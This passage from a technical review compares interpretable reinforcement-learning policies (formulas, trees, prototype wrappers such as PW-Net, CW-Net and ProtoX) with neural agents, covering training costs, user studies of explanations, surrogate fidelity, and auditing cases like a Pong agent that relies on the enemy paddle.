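| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 718 | 223 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 | 193 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,257 | 2,937 |

The formula scores higher than the ordinary network in seven of the nine games and only slightly lower in the other two. Some of the network's runs went badly (its spread in Enduro is 730), so it is safer to conclude that the formula matches the network than that it outperforms it.

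Luo and colleagues then removed one part at a time and compared the results on five games. Without a neural teacher to copy, the formula actor trained directly on reward and did worse in three of the five. Few studies test the same formulas trained both ways. Freezing the perception module, so that reward could no longer adjust it, lowered the return in all five games, and skipping its pre-training lowered it in four. The largest part of INSIGHT's success therefore seems to come from using reward to adjust the formula's inputs.

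The result for the network that reads coordinates is also evidence that reward training was missing good policies. In BeamRider, this network earned less than half as much as the formula, although a network can represent far more policies than a short formula can with the same kind of input. Their perception modules were trained separately but had almost equal average errors in BeamRider. Luo and colleagues suggest that coordinates and short formulas can't express all the policies an agent passes through while it explores. Representing only the final, good policy is easier.

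Luo and colleagues' explanation of why adjusting the perception module helps is less convincing. Training on reward made the coordinates of the important objects more accurate in eight games. In Breakout it made them less accurate, with an error of 5.4 compared with 2.5 for the frozen version (both multiplied by 100), yet they report that the full method did better there too. The adjusted coordinates may also carry other information that helps the formula choose actions, in which case they no longer mean exactly what their names suggest.

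### Copying programs and linear policies since 2024

Some recent copies match their teachers without any reward step. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that INTERPRETER, which copies a network into a tree-shaped program, achieves returns equal to the teacher's. Its tests are oblique, meaning that one test can combine several features, such as the difference in height between the ball and the paddle in Pong. A tree that tests one number at a time would need many branches to express that difference, so oblique tests can bring a program of moderate size closer to the teacher. In the 2025 experiments by Kohler and colleagues, however, copies fell short of their teachers on average in Atari games and on the walking robots.

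*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025), the most recent attempt to repair copying, uses reward information without a new search on reward. It copies a network into a linear policy using a fixed set of recordings. Like the tree objective of Li and colleagues, its objective combines the expert's advantages with a penalty for disagreement. In the paper's example of a trader, prices hardly move most of the time, so it makes little difference whether the trader buys. A few large moves determine most of the profit, and a simple policy should use its limited capacity on those moments.

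They derive the objective from a lower bound on the student's return,

$$J(\pi_L)-J(\pi_B)\ \ge\ \bar A-\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,d^2 ,$$

where $\bar A$ is the average advantage, in the expert's estimate, of the student's actions in the states the expert visits, and $d$ is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, summed over actions. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, no return can exceed 100, but the formula multiplies $d^2$ by 495,000. The bound is informative only if $d$ is below about 0.014. A student that is certain to take a different action in a single state has a $d$ of 2. The bound explains why both terms belong in the objective, but it guarantees next to nothing for a simple student.

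Dispoto and colleagues report that their method can outperform behaviour cloning on some tasks, particularly in trading. They say they want a linear policy that resembles the expert and performs similarly, not the best linear policy. Because the advantages are the expert's own, a student trained this way would still choose the ledge.

### What each route costs

An engineer who already has a well-trained black-box network only has to record its actions and fit the copy. One who starts from nothing must train the network first, so copying takes at least as much experience as training the network. Published comparisons don't always make clear which case they describe.

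The two searches of Hein and colleagues can be compared fairly directly because both relied on the same recorded data. For pole balancing, neither needed more than 10,000 steps, or about four minutes of operation. They differed in the amount of computation. Over 1,000 generations, the reward version tested 1,000 formulas per generation, each from 1,000 starting states for 100 steps, for a total of about 100 billion simulated steps. Over the same number of generations, the copying version compared 10,000 formulas per generation with 70,000 recorded actions, for a total of about 700 billion comparisons.

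Each simulated step also runs several small neural networks, so the reward version probably still took more arithmetic. On the Industrial Benchmark, copying needed about 100 times as many evaluations as reward training for each of the three controls, and still failed. Copying also needed a neural policy, which Hein and colleagues first had to train in the world model.

INSIGHT's figure of 10 million steps excludes the training of another neural agent, which also ran for 10 million steps. The 10,000 frames for INSIGHT's perception module came from the last million of those steps. An engineer without such an agent would need about 20 million steps in total. The formula matched the return of the network that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, but that network trained for only half as many steps.

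PROPEL needs access to the task and its reward throughout, because it trains a new correction network in every cycle. It reduces driving somewhat by reusing old recordings, relabelled with the current teacher's actions. Verma and colleagues ran it on an ordinary workstation with one graphics card. Their cars crashed far less often during training than those of the DDPG agents, which trained for 600 episodes per track. Fewer crashes would matter for a physical car. The method of Dispoto and colleagues needs the least new experience, since it can work entirely from old recordings, but it requires a trained expert whose advantages can be estimated.

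Hand-written starting points also require human knowledge, which neither training steps nor computing time measures. On the two hardest race tracks, PROPEL succeeded only when it began from a controller that a person had designed.

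## What users and auditors get from each kind of policy

Making a policy readable can lower its return, lengthen training or require a specialist's work, which is justified only if the explanation helps somebody. A user, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car, needs to know when to trust the policy and when to take over. An auditor needs to find faults in an agent that somebody else built and may already have deployed. Researchers have tested several kinds of readable policy with people, but none of the studies described here compared a copied policy with a reward-trained one of the same form.

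### Predicting when a car will fail

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (2023), which introduced PW-Net, included a user study. People who used PW-Net were better at judging when to trust the agent, and did better at their task, than people who had a black box or a standard kind of explanation. The comparison with standard explanations makes it less likely that the benefit came just from having extra information.

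Vamshi and Yang ran a similar study in Car Racing with the prototypes that their own method selects. Two groups of 25 people judged the same 20 scenes. Ten came from the ordinary game, where the agent drove safely, and ten came from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles, where the agent failed. One group saw the prototype images. The researchers told the other group only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Everyone rated, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely.

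The two groups gave similar ratings on the familiar scenes. On the unfamiliar ones, the people who saw prototypes correctly rated the car as less safe, while the control group tended to overestimate its safety. General suspicion caused by the prototypes doesn't explain this difference, because it would have lowered ratings on the familiar scenes too.

The prototypes may have helped simply by making unusual scenes easier to notice. Each one is a picture of ordinary driving, and a person who has just looked at four of them will notice that none contains a red obstacle. The agent failed in every unfamiliar scene and succeeded in every familiar one, so people could predict the outcome just by noticing whether a scene was unusual. A few random frames from the agent's recordings might have helped just as much without explaining anything about how the agent chooses. A third group that saw random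 frames could have settled this.

Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. They rated the automatically selected prototypes as highly as the hand-picked ones for acceleration, but slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions. The two versions earn almost the same return in Car Racing, so return doesn't show which prototypes are clearer to people.

### Concepts on a dashboard

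Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, applied the idea behind PW-Net to a real car. Their black box is a planner that learned from 80 hours of human driving. In each situation, it scores several possible paths by how closely they resemble human driving and picks the highest-scoring one. Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), replaces the planner's last layer with a layer of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". A new scoring layer then takes only the values of these concepts as input.

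Both new layers train together while the rest of the network stays fixed. The concept layer learns from labelled scenes, and the scoring layer learns to choose the same paths as the original planner. CW-Net is therefore a copy that keeps the original planner's encoder, like PW-Net. In simulation, its driving differed from the original planner's by less than 1 per cent on every measure.

In two cases, the dashboard suggested a cause for the car's behavior that people could then test. On a private track, the car repeatedly stopped just before a pick-up zone, which the safety driver thought was the cause. The dashboard showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", so the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, and it set off again. Elsewhere, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone while the dashboard showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there.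 The team removed the cone, and the car still braked at the same spot.

The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the planner received no information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this cyclist, but a separate emergency system had stopped the car. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the driver had assumed the car was stopping because it detected the cyclist. The car's behaviour alone gave no reason to doubt this.

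Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of these incidents to nine drivers and engineers from the car's developer, Motional, and to 30 people recruited online. Participants chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if the situation changed, both before and after seeing the concepts. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved their understanding of the reasons, and larger improvements correlated with better predictions. The study had no separate control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice or from repeating what the display showed.

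The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes another study, with 99 people, that made a stronger comparison by testing the concept display against information about speed and steering. The concepts improved people's predictions in surprising situations. The recordings came from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person, not the planner, was driving the car. Drivers needed time to interpret the display's percentages, and it is still unknown whether such a display prevents crashes.

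The concept values are also often wrong about the road. On scenes that CW-Net had not trained on, the average precision was 23 per cent, so on average fewer than one in four of the scenes it assigned to a concept belonged there. Yet the car drove as well as before, possibly because the values contain useful information that their names don't describe. Researchers on concept-based models call this problem leakage. The path would still depend only on these values, as Kenny and colleagues emphasise, but the name "close to cyclist" would not fully describe what its value measures.

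### Following a small tree

A person can check a small decision tree by hand, but even a tree small enough to count as interpretable can still be hard for many people to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict where an agent would move in a 20-by-20 maze, using a tree that tested the agent's coordinates and whether an obstacle blocked its way. Small trees had four or five leaves, and large ones had nine or ten. Of the 87 participants, 36 failed the practice questions twice, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The participants were online workers with little training, and professional users would probably do better.

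Narayanan and colleagues also tested trees that described a policy partly by comparison with a rule participants had memorised. Some leaves described the agent's action only as the same as that of "Alice", who moves up in one half of the maze and down in the other. Complete trees worked better on at least one measure when they were the same size as these trees or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. Describing a new policy as an old one with exceptions may therefore save less effort than its length suggests.

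The maze policies were randomly generated rules, and the trees matched them in more than 99 per cent of states. The study therefore measured how well people read trees, separately from how well trees represent agents. The two are easier to confuse in other studies. *ReShap* gave 50 people a decision tree copied from a Ms. Pac-Man agent and asked them which action the tree would choose in several states. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) used the same design with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning.

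A correct answer in these two studies shows that a person can follow the tree, but not that they understand the agent. Both studies chose the tree partly because it outperformed the agent, so the tree and the agent must act differently in some states that matter. Someone who reads the tree perfectly will be wrong about what the agent does in those states. This is a serious problem if the agent stays in control, but it isn't a problem if the tree replaces the agent.

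Both studies also asked participants how much they trusted the tree. High trust is not necessarily a benefit. In Vamshi and Yang's unfamiliar scenes, people who understood the situation better trusted the car less.

### Whose reasons a surrogate gives

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against explaining black boxes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a surrogate cannot agree with the black box everywhere, because it would then make the black box unnecessary. The explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree, and even where they agree, the surrogate may have reached the same answer from different information.

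Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that race affected the scores. Rudin replied that COMPAS might depend on age and criminal history in a way that the simple model couldn't represent. Race could then help the simple model fit the scores even if COMPAS depended on race only through its correlation with those two factors.

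A surrogate with high fidelity can still give misleading explanations. At the 95 per cent fidelity that ProtoX reaches in Pong, a surrogate explains an action the agent didn't take in one state out of 20. These errors are more common just after the agent changes its action, which is often when people want an explanation. Even when the surrogate and the agent choose the same action, their reasons may differ.

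Rudin recommends using an interpretable model to make the decisions, which leaves open how engineers should train it. If a small tree copies a network and then replaces it, its explanations describe its own decisions, just as a reward-trained tree's do. The same is true of PW-Net, at least for the steps after the encoder, if it controls the car. If the original agent stays in control and PW-Net only supplies explanations, PW-Net becomes a surrogate. In Pong, going by Borzillo and colleagues' measurements, it would then explain the wrong action about one time in nine.

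An auditor often can't choose which model is in control. If a company has already deployed an agent, a tree trained separately on the task reward would reveal nothing about that agent. A surrogate is trained to copy the agent, and making one may require very little cooperation from the company. ProtoX, for example, learns only from recordings, which a company might share even if it wouldn't share the network.

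Rudin's objection still limits what an auditor can conclude. An auditor can use a surrogate to find a possible reason for the agent's behaviour, but has to test the agent itself to confirm it, for example by removing the traffic cone. Auditors can do this if they can run the agent, and if they can also inspect its network, they could analyse it directly, as Poupart and colleagues prefer. An auditor with only recordings can describe the agent's behaviour with some confidence, but not its reasons.

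### The Mario agent that never jumps

Ragodos and colleagues showed how such a diagnosis might work by deliberately training a bad agent for Super Mario Bros. It never jumps, so the first enemy it meets, a Goomba, always kills it. They trained ProtoX on recordings of this agent and found that the prototype closest to the fatal state was a frame from the start of the game, where the way is clear and running to the right is safe.

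Ragodos and colleagues then covered parts of the prototype image one at a time and measured how much its similarity to the fatal state changed. Only the sky seemed to matter. A second ProtoX, trained on a good agent, matched the same state to a frame in which Mario jumps and hits a brick to kill a Goomba, and the important area was around Mario. They conclude that the bad agent fails because it looks only at the sky.

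The evidence supports part of this conclusion. The recordings show that the agent acts the same way whether it faces a Goomba or a clear path, and the prototype makes this easy to see. But ProtoX has its own encoder and never had access to the agent's network, so covering the sky shows only what ProtoX relies on. If an agent nearly always runs to the right, a copy can predict its action from almost any part of the image, including the sky, even if the agent relies on another part or ignores the image altogether.

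Running the agent on images with a changed sky would test the claim directly. The example was also easy, because the researchers had created the fault and anyone could see it by watching a few seconds of play. A harder test would give auditors agents with hidden faults and compare how many they found with and without ProtoX.

### What the encoder hides

Wrappers such as PW-Net reuse the agent's encoder, so covering part of an image tests features that the agent itself uses. But people still can't interpret the encoder. They see two pictures and a similarity score, and naturally assume that the score reflects what the pictures visibly have in common.

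Most of the evidence against this assumption comes from image classifiers that use prototypes similarly. *PIP-Net* (2023) describes a "semantic gap" between what looks similar to people and what a network treats as similar. For example, if photographs of dogs often include the sun, a network may learn one prototype for both the dog and the sun. PIP-Net's training method is designed to bring its similarities closer to human vision.

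*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) asked 15 people to guess a class of everyday images from its prototypes. When the network was a tree of prototypes, people often guessed wrong because many prototypes were irrelevant to the class. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) found that people were right 51.5 per cent of the time when they saw one image for each prototype, which was not clearly better than guessing, and 62.1 per cent when they saw several.

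Several images probably help because they show which features stay the same. Ragodos and colleagues used a similar method for Seaquest, overlaying the 60 most similar states. For a prototype in which the submarine rises, the submarine's position stayed roughly the same while the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers varied. A reader who saw only the prototype frame couldn't have known which of these features mattered.

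Prototypes can also be misleading. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes a handwritten-digit classifier that made accurate predictions but had prototypes that looked like a 0 and were treated internally more like a 1. This was a deliberate demonstration, but according to the paper, the same thing can happen by accident. None of the policy studies described here includes a comparable test. However, PW-Net's success with averaged prototypes suggests that a policy can earn a good return even if its prototypes are misleading.

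Policies that work on raw state variables, such as the mountain car formula or the prototypes of Akrour and colleagues, don't have this problem. "Velocity" has a clear meaning, and anyone can recalculate a state's similarity to a prototype from joint angles and speeds. The purpose of an action can still be unclear, as with some of SMOSE's controllers, but a reader can work out exactly when the policy will take it.

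Wrappers tend to lose less return than small policies on raw states, but they explain less. They may be enough for a user who only needs to recognise unfamiliar situations, but probably not for an auditor who needs to know which part of the state caused an action.

### The enemy's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the computer's paddle is programmed to follow the ball, so its height closely tracks the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that neural agents had learned to rely on this enemy paddle. The agents scored highly, and maps of the important parts of the image suggested sensible reasons for their actions. But when the researchers made the enemy paddle invisible, while leaving it in play, the agents couldn't catch the ball.

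They found this shortcut using a policy with named inputs. The policy takes a list of the objects on screen, calculates relations between them such as distance and speed, and passes these to a small neural network. The network learns from reward, and the researchers then copy it into a decision tree. Anyone reading the tree can see where it tests the distance to the enemy's paddle. A prototype image would be much less helpful, because it would show the ball and both paddles regardless of which one the agent was following.

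Training does not remove the shortcut because the ordinary game does not penalise it. Let $b$ be the height of the ball and $e$ the height of the enemy's paddle. As long as $e\approx b$, a policy that moves towards $b$ and one that moves towards $e$ choose the same action in almost every state and earn almost the same return, so they cannot be distinguished by the task reward or by a teacher's recorded actions.

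Reward training can therefore produce the shortcut, as it did here, and a copy can inherit it. A copy can also learn the shortcut from a teacher that never used it, because a student that follows the enemy's paddle will reproduce the recorded actions of a teacher that follows the ball. The student's fidelity could be close to 100 per cent. The two policies act differently only when $b$ and $e$ separate, for example in a modified game where the enemy's paddle stops moving after it returns the ball. Delfosse and colleagues used this game and the one with the invisible paddle as tests.

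They corrected the fault by removing the distance to the enemy's paddle from the policy's inputs before training, which forced the policy to use the ball. The same repair should work for a copy, because in recordings of the ordinary game, a student that can't see the enemy's paddle can still predict its teacher's actions from the ball. DAgger could undo the repair if it ran in the modified game, because a teacher that relies on the enemy's paddle would give wrong labels whenever the ball and that paddle were apart.

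Named inputs also let people correct the reward. Delfosse and colleagues could add a bonus or penalty for any relation, such as the distance between the player and the ball. In the game Kangaroo, agents guided this way completed the level as intended every time. Across nine games, the guided trees scored about as well as the neural agents or better. However, the researchers supplied the object positions, so the experiment did not test recognising objects from pixels, a step that normally uses an opaque network.

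A missing input is harder to fix by copying the agent. CW-Net had a concept for cyclists and trained on scenes with labels for them, but it kept the planner's frozen encoder, which received no information about cyclists. It therefore reproduced the planner's blind spot, which is how the safety driver noticed it. If engineers had meant CW-Net to be a safer replacement for the planner, the same blind spot would have been dangerous.
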